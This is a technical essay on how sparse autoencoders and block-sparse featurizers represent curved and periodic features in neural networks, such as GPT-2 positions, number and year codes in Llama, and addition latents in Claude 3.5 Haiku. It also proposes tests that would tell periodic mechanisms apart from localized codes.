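Reconstruction is perfect in all three rows, so they differ only in the penalty. With four latents, the SAE has two axes, each with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative. Adding latents lowers the penalty, but by less and less. With n latents, its excess over 1 is roughly (π/n)²/3, so doubling the number of latents cuts the excess to about a quarter.

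A trained SAE can only approximate these values, because the exact activation peaks sharply at each latent's preferred direction, while a ReLU latent's activation follows the rounded top of a cosine. The difference is small when there are many tiles.

How much finer tiling helps also depends on the kind of penalty. If the penalty depends only on the number of active latents, finer tiling doesn't reduce it, because almost every point on the circle still takes two active latents. But if the SAE can use only one active latent for the circle, finer tiling reduces the error, because the SAE has to approximate each point with the nearest latent's direction. The average squared error is then 18 per cent of the vector's squared length with four latents, 5 per cent with eight and 0.6 per cent with 24.

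### How many latents a circle attracts

When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the total loss fell slowly as they added latents, and the circle could absorb dozens before the loss levelled off. Their concern was that an SAE might use latents to tile a common quantity more finely instead of learning rare features. They modelled training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data. If feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of inputs and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) with nᵢ latents, the SAE minimizes

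Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

When a binary feature is on, its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, so learning the feature reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ).

Suppose λ = 0.1 in the loss formula for the circle, and the circle is active a thousand times as often as the rarest feature the SAE has learned. A ninth latent on the circle then reduces the loss more than a latent for another rare feature would, but a tenth reduces it less, so the circle gets nine. If the circle is active a million times as often, it gets about 90 latents, which is a lot for one circle but a tiny part of a dictionary large enough to contain such rare features.

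Shapes with more dimensions can take a much larger share. In the general version of the model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and a feature's loss falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and finer tiles for common features take up most of the new latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature had this gradual kind of loss. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

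SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause this problem for most plausible values of α. The value of α in real networks is unknown. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in two public SAEs for Gemma. However, the frequencies they measured fall as i^−0.57 and i^−0.74, and in their notation this exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative and the problem would not arise. They also estimate 0.07 to 0.34 from the scaling laws of language models, but call this estimate highly speculative.

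The result also changes if the vectors vary in length. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiments with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. The loss then stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the dimension of the space the feature occupies. For a circle, that is four latents, the two-axis solution. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling, because features in real networks do vary in intensity.

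The likely explanation is that the encoder's threshold makes the width of a latent's arc depend on the radius. A latent that fires within 45° of its preferred direction at radius 1 has a threshold of cos 45°, or 0.71. With that threshold, it fires within 69° at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every radius, and that arc is half the circle. Number codes may be less affected than most features because a numeral is either in the text or not, but this depends on how much the surrounding text changes the length of the number's vector.

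Fine tiling should be easy to detect, because it makes neighbouring decoder directions nearly parallel. With 24 latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired on 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a curve for these characters during training and then lost the redundant latents.

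### Position latents in GPT-2

GPT-2's position code is a good test case because the true curve is known. The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors and adds one to each token's embedding. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes the shape these vectors form along their leading principal components. Gibson (2025) showed in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2* that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Most of the curve is therefore close to the fixed-radius case, in which finer tiling lowers the loss.

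In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on the sum of the token and position vectors. Since the input is only this sum, they could run the SAE on every token at every position and average each latent's activation over all tokens. Only about 50 latents depended clearly on position. The first few positions had their own latents, and most of the other positional latents covered a range of positions. The latents for position were separate from those for tokens.

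The SAE's training data contained only the first 128 positions, but there were still fewer latents than positions. Chughtai and Lau attribute this to the high similarity of adjacent position vectors, since the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicate latents.

Past position 128, the reconstruction became very poor, and latents for early positions became active again. A latent that looks localized over the tested range may therefore respond again outside it. Such a latent is not necessarily periodic. The SAE was not trained to reconstruct those later vectors, so nothing kept its latents from firing there.

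Chughtai and Lau also warn that accurately labeling every latent would still miss the main structure. The helix lies in how the decoder directions are arranged, which a list of ranges does not describe.

### Separate latents or one latent per number

With several periods, an SAE can also combine them in a single latent. Suppose a number's vector is the sum of k orthogonal components of length 1. The SAE can represent each component with a separate active latent, for a total L1 penalty of k. Alternatively, it can use a conjunctive latent, which fires only for one combination of phases. This latent's decoder direction is the sum of the k unit vectors divided by √k, which gives it length 1. Its activation must then be √k, so the total L1 penalty is √k.

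The drawback is the size of the dictionary. Separate latents require as many latents as the tile counts of the components added together, and conjunctive latents require as many as the tile counts multiplied together. For the numbers 0 to 99, with one component for the units digit and one for the tens digit, the two solutions are:

| | Separate latents | Conjunctive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
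| Active latents for 37 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |
| Where these latents fire | One at 7, 17, 27 and so on; the other from 30 to 39 | Only at 37 |

In the separate solution, the latent for the units digit 7 fires for every number ending in 7, so its tuning curve repeats every ten numbers. A conjunctive latent has a single narrow peak, like a place cell. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors. For the code with periods 7, 11 and 13, the separate solution uses 31 latents and has a sparsity penalty of 3, while the conjunctive solution uses 1,001 latents and has a penalty of 1.73.

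The value of the larger dictionary depends on how common numbers are. With λ = 0.1, conjunctive latents for 0 to 99 reduce the loss by 0.059 each time one of these numbers occurs. If all hundred numbers are equally common, the 80 extra latents reduce the average loss more than 80 new on-off features would, once each of those features is less than about a twelfth as common as a single number such as 37. The reduction is smaller if the components differ in strength. If the tens component is a fifth as long as the units component, the difference in L1 norm falls from 0.59 to 0.18.

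A small dictionary should therefore contain residue-class latents, and a large one should contain localized latents. This prediction of the simple model assumes components at right angles, a single penalty, and training that finds the solution with the lowest loss. The switch could be gradual. The most common numbers should get their own latents first, and the latent for the units digit 7 would then stop responding to common numbers that end in 7, leaving gaps in its tuning curve.

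An ordinary encoder can compute a conjunctive latent if its threshold is high enough. A detector that adds the evidence for a units digit of 7 and a tens digit of 3 gives a total of 2 for 37. If each value of each digit has its own direction, numbers that share only one digit with 37 total 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 excludes them. If the digits lie on circles, 36, 38, 27 and 47 all total 1.81. A conjunctive latent with a threshold slightly below 1.81 would then have a main peak at 37 and smaller peaks at 27 and 47.

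A tight limit on how many latents can fire at once can lead an SAE to learn latents that mix features, even when its dictionary is small. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) analyses an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time, on data with two features at right angles. If the features sometimes occur together, latents that mix them give a lower reconstruction loss. In two-digit numbers, the units and tens components always occur together, so this effect should be strong. Whether an SAE mixes them should therefore depend on both the number of latents and the number allowed to fire.

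Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found contrary evidence in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They trained SAEs on artificial vectors built from 70 known features, then compared the latents that fired for two features together with those that fired for each alone. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the pair activated nearly the same latents as the two features did separately, so extra width did not produce conjunctive latents. But 70 features form 2,415 pairs, and if the features occur independently, any particular pair is rare. A latent for one pair would then reduce the training loss very little, unlike a latent for a common number.

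Latents in real language models were less tidy. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which latents remained active on the noun. If latents combined by simple addition, all those for "shovel" would have remained active, but many did not. This may be partly because the model represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel, so the result is not clear evidence of conjunctive latents either.

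### Place cells from grid-like inputs

Neuroscientists had already shown that a constraint on the output can turn waves into bumps. The clearest mathematical result comes from Sengupta, Tepper and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*. They considered networks that give similar inputs similar activity, by minimizing

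Σ (x·x′ − α − y·y′)²

over all pairs of inputs x and x′. Here y and y′ are the corresponding activity patterns, which cannot be negative, and α is a threshold. If activity could be negative and α were zero, the best solution would be a projection onto the leading principal components. For points on a ring, these are a sine and a cosine.

Forbidding negative activity makes each unit's response localized. Two inputs with a similarity below α should have activity patterns at right angles, and non-negative patterns are at right angles only if no unit is active in both. The same unit therefore has to avoid responding to two inputs that lie far apart.

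For a simplified version of the objective, Sengupta and colleagues studied data with enough symmetry to carry any input to any other, as rotation does on a ring. They proved that some optimal solution then consists of transformed copies of a single tuning curve. For the ring, they derived the curve

u(θ) = A·[cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊

where φ is the unit's preferred angle, ψ is half the width of its response, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. This is the same truncated cosine that a ReLU latent computes on a circle. The derivation for the ring shows only that the curve meets a condition every optimum must meet, but simulations with a finite number of units gave nearly the same shape.

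Exact symmetry does not seem essential. In *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), localized units tile a set of handwritten zeros, and in *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) they tile a ring with unevenly spaced data. An SAE minimizes reconstruction error instead of matching similarities, so the theorem does not cover it. But an SAE's activity also cannot be negative, and the argument relies mostly on that constraint.

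Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott applied a similar idea to a simulated rat in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (2007). As the rat moved around a virtual room, a network processed its view in several layers, each of which extracted the image features that changed most slowly. The last of these layers produced a grid-like code for position. A final linear step turned this code into place cells by finding sparse combinations of the layer's outputs. With other patterns of movement, the same network produced head-direction cells instead.

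A linear step cannot add information, so the position was already present in the grid-like code. This makes the model a good precedent for localized latents on top of a distributed code, but a weaker one for a code with several isolated periods. Franzius and colleagues extracted features in order from slow to fast, so their code is probably closer to the smooth waves that PCA finds than to a few grid modules.

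*Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs* (Lian and Burkitt, 2021) models place cells by non-negative sparse coding of inputs that include grid cells, which is closer to what an SAE does. The same framework also describes granule cells, which are in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus and fire at several places without a regular pattern. An SAE might similarly learn latents that each respond to several irregularly spaced numbers, rather than to a whole residue class or a single number.

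### Capture, shattering and dilution

The most extensive study of what SAEs do with curved codes is by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They assume that an activation vector is a sum of points from several curves or surfaces, and describe three ways in which an SAE can represent one of them:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
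- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and almost none of the stretches overlap.
- In dilution, many latents overlap at every point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

By definition, an SAE captures a curve only if it uses no more latents than the dimension of the space containing the curve, which is two for a circle. This is too strict for a ReLU SAE, because two nonnegative latents can reconstruct only the arc between their directions. Unless a bias shifts the circle, the SAE needs at least three latents to cover it, or four if it uses the two-axis solution.

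Bhalla and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data. They made 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, helices, spheres and tori, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four different shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at a time.

Capture was measured by choosing the decoder directions that best explained a shape, one at a time, and checking how well the activations of just those latents rebuilt it. Capture was highest with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active. With many more, redundant latents fired at every point and each became less specific.

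However, the best setting depends on the measure. Another method, which groups latents by how they fire together, worked best with about 8 to 16 active latents. This range makes more sense geometrically, because four of the shapes occupy between ten and eleven dimensions on average.

### SAEs trained on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then studied nine quantities in layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, including temperatures, ages, weekdays, colours and years, and found smooth curves or surfaces for many of them. These shapes affect what the model does, because moving the activity gradually from the average vector for one value to the average vector for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

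They trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of text: standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activity.

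None of the five kinds achieved compact capture. When the researchers rebuilt each shape from a growing number of selected latents, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the dimension of the space around the shape. Individual latents rebuilt local patches that together covered the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution. The result is an average over quantities and types of SAE, so a particular curve in a particular SAE could still be close to one of the other two cases.

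The individual latents differed considerably between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when the researchers compared only the activations on one curve. We would expect this if many different sets of tiles can describe the same curve. The variation between SAEs also means that the exact boundaries of a latent's range are weak evidence about the model.

### Year latents with a period of ten

Years provide the most direct evidence on periodic codes. Bhalla and colleagues prompted Llama with sentences of the form "The date is 1937" for 199 different years and plotted the activations of the ten most important latents in each SAE. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit that fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

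This is the separate solution from the example of units and tens. A last-digit latent fires for a residue class, a decade latent fires for one range, and together they identify the year. The same dictionary contains both periodic tuning curves (the last-digit latents) and localized ones (the decade latents) for one quantity. A researcher who looked at only one kind of latent would see only that kind of code.

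The result fits the prediction for small dictionaries but is not a strong test of it. Whether a dictionary of 32,768 latents counts as small depends on how common single years are compared with the rarest features the SAE learned. A better test would be to train SAEs of increasing width on the same activity, with the same number of active latents, and check whether latents for single years replace those for last digits.

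Tokenization also offers a simpler explanation for these latents. Llama 3 splits "1937" into the tokens "193" and "7", and Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activity at the last token. A latent that fires every ten years may therefore just detect the token "7", while the information about the decade has to come from the token before it. The input already separated the last digit from the decade, so these latents do not show how an SAE divides a periodic code that the model has computed itself. Two-digit numbers would avoid the problem, because Llama 3 encodes each one as a single token.

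### Grouping latents by how they fire together

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher needs a way to find the ones that belong together. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents for the units and tens of a number may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They recorded only whether each latent was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted the distribution

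p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent given the rest.

Couplings should be positive when a group captures a curve, because the whole group fires at once, and negative when the curve is shattered, because one latent takes over from another along it. Dilution should produce a mixture of the two. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group by the average sign of its couplings, which ranges from −1 to 1.

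The researchers compared five measures of relatedness on the three most important latents for each of three quantities: colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activations did not. The test covered only nine latents, which they had already chosen using labelled data.

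Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE without labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. They still call such grouping a workaround, because latents with mixed responses blur the couplings. They would prefer new methods that treat a whole curve as the basic unit, for example by activating groups of latents together.

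The average sign is also a poor summary for a code with several components. One example is the 20 separate latents for the units and tens digits of 0 to 99, in text where only some tokens are numbers. The 90 pairs of latents for two different units digits or two different tens digits should have negative couplings, because the latents in each pair never fire together. The 100 pairs of one units latent and one tens latent should have positive couplings, because both latents fire only when a number is present. The average sign would then be (100 − 90)/190, or about 0.05.

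By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, this counts as dilution, even though every latent has a precise meaning and none is redundant. The full pattern of couplings is more informative: the latents form two blocks, with latents in the same block excluding one another and positive couplings between the blocks. In the conjunctive solution, all 100 latents exclude one another, so the average sign is −1 and the code counts as shattered.

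## Whether localized latents hide a periodic mechanism

A dictionary of conjunctive latents, one for each number from 0 to 99, can reconstruct a periodic number code exactly, even though each latent looks like a place cell. These latents are ideal for detecting which number a model is processing, but they can mislead a researcher who wants to predict how the model will behave when part of its activity changes.

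### What counts as hiding

A latent-level account lists the latents for a quantity, the tuning curve of each one, and its effect on later layers. Localized latents hide a periodic mechanism if all of these conditions hold:

- The latents rebuild the activations well enough for the model to perform its task as usual.
- Each latent responds to one range of values.
- Later layers use a component of the activations that repeats within the tested range, so the latent-level account predicts the effects of some interventions wrongly.

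Suppose a model represents each number by four equally strong components with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and uses only the period-2 component to decide whether the number is odd. According to the latent-level account, the latent for 37 leads to the answer "odd", and this account matches the model's behavior on every normal input. If we remove the period-2 component from the vector for 37, the vector's match with the latent for 37 falls from 4 to 3, but the next-best matches, 27 and 47, reach only 2.81. The latent for 37 is still the most active, so the account still predicts "odd", but the model has lost the only information it used for the decision and can answer only at chance.

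The dictionary still contains the periodic structure. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry of the activations, and that the issue is whether it organizes this geometry usefully. In the example, the periods appear in the angles between the decoder directions, but a list of tuning curves omits those angles.

A latent-level account can also be longer than necessary and still make the right predictions. For example, ten latents might tile the period-10 circle, one for each last digit. The account would then need ten entries instead of a single angle, but it would correctly predict what happens when an edit moves the activity from one digit to another. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax", because the dictionary breaks one object into many pieces and interactions. They regard the ten character-count latents in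 Claude 3.5 Haiku and the curve they tile as two descriptions of the same thing.

The code may also really be localized, like the one for Haiku's character count, in which case there is no periodic mechanism to hide.

A broad latent that responds equally to all the numbers from 30 to 39 cannot reproduce waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, because these waves average to zero over any ten consecutive numbers. If the waves account for only 5 per cent of the variance, an SAE made of such latents can still explain the other 95 per cent. The periodic component is then in the reconstruction error, and the first condition fails. A researcher can check for this by substituting the SAE's reconstruction into the model and seeing whether the last digits of the model's answers are still right.

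### Addition latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For each latent, they plotted the activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, on a grid with one number on each axis. A latent that depends on the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digit of each number produces a regular lattice of points.

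For 36 + 59, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. One latent fires when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it activates latents for sums that end in 5. Another fires when a number near 36 is added to a number near 60, and it activates a latent for sums near 92. The two paths together give 95. Almost none of the latents represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

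The researchers call latents such as the one for 6 and 9 "lookup table" latents, and they explain why the transcoder needs them. Before its nonlinear function, a latent adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so its input has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a latent fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the latent must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no latent can respond in a single step to every pair that adds up to 5 and to nothing else. The lookup latents provide the intermediate step.

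Interventions supported the division into paths. Reversing the sign of the latents for the last digit 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the latents for the last digit 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit this pattern, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Reversing the lookup latent for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

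The same lookup latent fired in ordinary text, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the publication year, 1995. Volume numbers rise by one a year, so the year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

### What these latents show if the code is a helix

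Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to three open models but not to Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis for Haiku. If Haiku does use a helix, its latents correctly show the helix's main division, between the short periods that determine the last digit and the components that give the approximate size. The last-digit latents also have visibly periodic tuning curves, like Llama's latents for the last digit of a year, so Haiku's addition latents do not hide the period of 10.

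Localized latents could still hide how Haiku computes the last digit. A lookup table for last digits has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. If the digits are represented on circles, one rule per period covers every entry. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire works through 6 + 8, which gives 0 on the period-2 circle, 4 on the period-5 circle and 4 on the period-10 circle. A lookup latent for 6 and 8 combines these three sums into one fact.

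A ReLU latent that reads a helix can look like an entry in a lookup table. For example, a latent could add the components with periods 2, 5 and 10 for both numbers, aligned to peak when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Its input is then 6 for that pair of digits and at most 3.5 for any other, so a threshold of 4 makes it respond to that pair alone. With only the period-10 components, the input would be 2 for the right pair and 1.81 for the closest wrong ones, so the threshold would have to be much more precise.

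Other findings favour treating the latents as the model's actual mechanism. Some important latents respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, a pattern that a few waves cannot describe well. Another promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100, and the number 360. These latents resemble the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. But the Anthropic researchers do not insist that their latents are the simplest way to divide the computation, and they suggest that some of the less important, roughly periodic latents may be artifacts of a periodic representation.

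A model can also use localized and periodic codes together. Among the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama3.1-8B, one with period 5 multiplies two readings in problems about hours. One reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. Two neurons with period 2 work similarly. One fires when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other distinguishes sums of two even numbers. Each neuron looks like a lookup entry, but it writes a direction on the circle for its period. The outputs of all the neurons with that period add up to a vector that points to the right remainder.

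The disagreement about Haiku is therefore mostly about whether later steps treat the ten possible last digits as unrelated items or as points on a few circles. Damage to one digit should produce a pattern of errors if the digits lie on circles, but need not favour any particular wrong digit if they are unrelated.

### Tests that separate the two accounts

Several tests can separate a periodic mechanism from a localized code. For the numbers 0 to 99, the expected results are:

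| Test | Periodic mechanism | Localized code |
|---|---|---|
| Plot each latent over the full range | Peaks at regular intervals, or a single peak | A single peak |
| Compute the spectrum of decoder similarities | Isolated spikes | Smooth decline |
| Leave 63 out of the SAE's training data | Latents for 53 and 73 respond to it | Latents for 62 and 64 respond to it |
| Remove the plane for one period | Errors at distances that depend on the period | Slightly more confusion between neighbours |
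| Advance the last-digit phase of 47 by eight | 45 | 47 |

Researchers often label a latent from the examples that activate it most. A latent for 37 with weaker peaks at 27 and 47 will look localized if 37 dominates these examples. Plotting the activation for every number reveals the other peaks, and the Anthropic researchers did this in grids covering all 10,000 sums. A repeating curve shows that the latent itself is periodic, but a single peak is much less conclusive because a conjunctive latent for a periodic code also has one.

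The decoder directions can distinguish these cases. Order the latents by the number at their peak, measure the cosine similarity between each pair, and take the Fourier transform over the difference between their numbers. With one latent per number and the four-component code, the latent for 37 is far more similar to the one for 47 than to the one for 38, so the spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. (A spike does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder, as Fu and colleagues proved.)

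This test works only if the latents' peaks are close together. If the peaks are ten numbers apart, every latent has the same phase on the period-10 circle, so the period-10 component adds the same amount to every similarity. The ten latents for Haiku's character count are too far apart to reveal a short period this way, so a researcher has to use the average activation vector for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

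Leaving out a number tests which other numbers the dictionary represents similarly. With the four-component code, an equal mixture of the directions for 53 and 73 has a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the missing vector for 63, while an equal mixture of those for 62 and 64 has a similarity of only 0.34. With overlapping bumps, 62 and 64 would reconstruct 63 better than 53 and 73 would. The test can also fail merely because the remaining latents' thresholds are too high for any of them to fire on 63.

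### Removing one period

The three tests so far concern the representation and the dictionary, but only an intervention can show what later layers use. If periods 2, 5 and 10 have equal weights, removing one produces a distinctive pattern of errors. In the table, the score for each last digit is the sum of the remaining cosines.

| Period removed | Score of the right digit | Strongest wrong digits | Their score |
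|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 or 4 away | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 away | 1.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 away | 1.31 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 away | 1.31 |

The distances wrap around, so 9 is one away from 0. Removing period 2 is the least informative choice, because a damaged localized code would also confuse a number with its immediate neighbours. Feucht and colleagues removed Llama's two period-2 neurons and found this confusion. Answers that were off by two after removing period 5, or off by four after removing period 10, would be much harder to explain with a localized code.

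A localized code also contains waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they are weak. With bumps of the form exp(−(n − i)²/8) on a ring of 100 numbers, these waves together hold about 3 per cent of the power. Removing them barely changes which numbers have similar codes.

The result is easier to interpret with a control, such as removing a random plane of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found from one set of features may also carry other features. They were less concerned about this for character counts, because the model represents the count almost everywhere in a text. Numerals are rarer, so the model may be more likely to reuse their planes for something else. If removing the period-5 plane also disrupts predictions on sentences without numbers, some of the arithmetic errors may come from that broader disruption.

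An unexpected intervention result isn't enough to show that latents hide a periodic mechanism either, because latent-level accounts often predict interventions imprecisely. The Anthropic researchers compared how perturbations affected the real model and a replacement model built from transcoder latents. One layer after the perturbation, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. A periodic mechanism should produce a particular pattern of errors, such as answers that are wrong by two, which general inaccuracy would not produce.

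### Rotating the last digit of 47

Suppose a model has to repeat the number 47, and a researcher rotates its components with periods 2, 5 and 10 as if the number had increased by eight. The period-2 component does not change, the period-5 circle turns by 216° and the period-10 circle turns by 288°. All three must match the same increase, because otherwise the period-10 circle could indicate an even digit while the period-2 component indicates an odd one. The researcher leaves the period-100 and linear components at 47.

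After the rotation, the last digit is 5, so the candidates are 5, 15, 25 and so on. Of these, 45 is the closest to the unchanged size. With equal weights on the four periods, 45 scores 3.99 and 55 scores 3.88, so the periodic account predicts 45. The gap is small because the period-100 circle changes little over ten numbers, but the linear component widens it.

The size of the rotation matters because advancing the last digit of 47 by three gives the same result as moving three places along a localized curve. The last digit becomes 0, and the closest number to 47 that ends in 0 is 50. The result would be 40 only if the model stored a separate tens digit that stayed at 4.

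| What the edit changes | Advance of three | Advance of eight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole value moves along the curve | 50 | 55 |
| The last digit changes and the approximate size stays | 50 | 45 |
| The last digit changes and a stored tens digit stays | 40 | 45 |
| Only the weak short-period waves of a localized code change | 47 | 47 |

Advancing by eight therefore distinguishes a periodic mechanism from a localized one, and advancing by three distinguishes the two kinds of periodic mechanism. Replacing the whole vector for 47 with the vector for 55 is a control, because it should give 55 under every account.

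In the localized case, the predicted answer is 47 because the rotation leaves nearly all of the activity unchanged. For the bump code above, the rotated vector is still most similar to the vector for 47. But an answer of 47 is not conclusive evidence for a localized code, because the researcher could have rotated the wrong planes or chosen a layer where the model had already copied the number elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues had to steer at ten times the normal strength, so other components may also outweigh a rotation at normal strength.

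Their steering does not replace this test, because they set all the chosen periods to the same target number, and we would expect much the same result if the code were localized. The useful case is one where the short periods correspond to one number and the long periods to another.

Haiku's answers of 98 and 91 show that a single pair of numbers can mislead. The answer 98 keeps the tens digit of 95 and is also the closest number to 95 that ends in 8, so it fits both a stored tens digit and an approximate size. A proper experiment would use many starting numbers and every advance from one to nine. If the model combines a last digit with an approximate size, its answer should be above the starting number for small advances and below it for large ones, switching at about five. If the model stores the tens digit, the switch should depend on the last digit of the starting number, since 41 can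 advance by eight without leaving the forties and 47 cannot.

No published study seems to run these tests on a set of localized SAE latents for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a fitted helix, and Feucht and colleagues worked with probes and neurons. The Anthropic researchers intervened on transcoder latents but did not rotate individual periods beneath them. It is therefore unknown whether any existing set of number latents meets the full definition of hiding.

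### Featurizers that select whole blocks

Another approach is to avoid cutting the curve into pieces in the first place. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which replace the single latent with a block of several directions. Block g has a list of coordinates z_g, which can be positive or negative, and a matrix D_g that turns them into a vector. The reconstruction is

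x̂ = Σ z_g·D_g

where the sum runs over the selected blocks. In two of the three versions, the featurizer computes the length ‖z_g‖ for every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths and sets the others to zero. The third version shrinks every block instead:

z_g → max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0)·z_g

A block is set to zero if its length is below the threshold θ. In all three versions, a block's length gives the strength of a feature, and its coordinates give the position on that feature. One block with two directions can represent a whole circle, and it stays active at every point on the circle.

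The selection depends only on length because the axes within a block are arbitrary. Rotating them changes the coordinates but does not change the subspace or the reconstruction. This is also why Fel and colleagues omit ReLU, which would restrict each block to the part of its subspace where all the coordinates are positive.

The test vectors were sums of points from a few known shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, along with some single-direction features. Each shape's score was the share of its variance reproduced by the block that best predicted its presence. The three versions of the block-sparse featurizer scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a single SAE direction cannot reproduce a sphere however well the SAE as a whole performs. The test also favours block-sparse featurizers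 because the data follow their assumptions.

Fel and colleagues had no known answer to compare with for activations from DINOv3, a vision model, so they measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the reduction from using blocks comes from specifying which units are active. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions must specify 48 active latents out of 24,576, which takes about 497 bits. Blocks of two to four directions usually gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

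### Curves in InceptionV1

Fel and colleagues also revisited a case of tiling in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Earlier work had found neurons that each detect curves in one range of orientations, and SAE latents that fill most of the gaps between them. A single 16-dimensional block responded at every orientation and reproduced the whole family as one connected curve.

Fel and colleagues then rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's output into waves. The wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, the wave with two cycles for 18 per cent and the wave with three for 12 per cent. The two-cycle wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, and they link it to an earlier observation that some curve-detecting neurons respond similarly to both.

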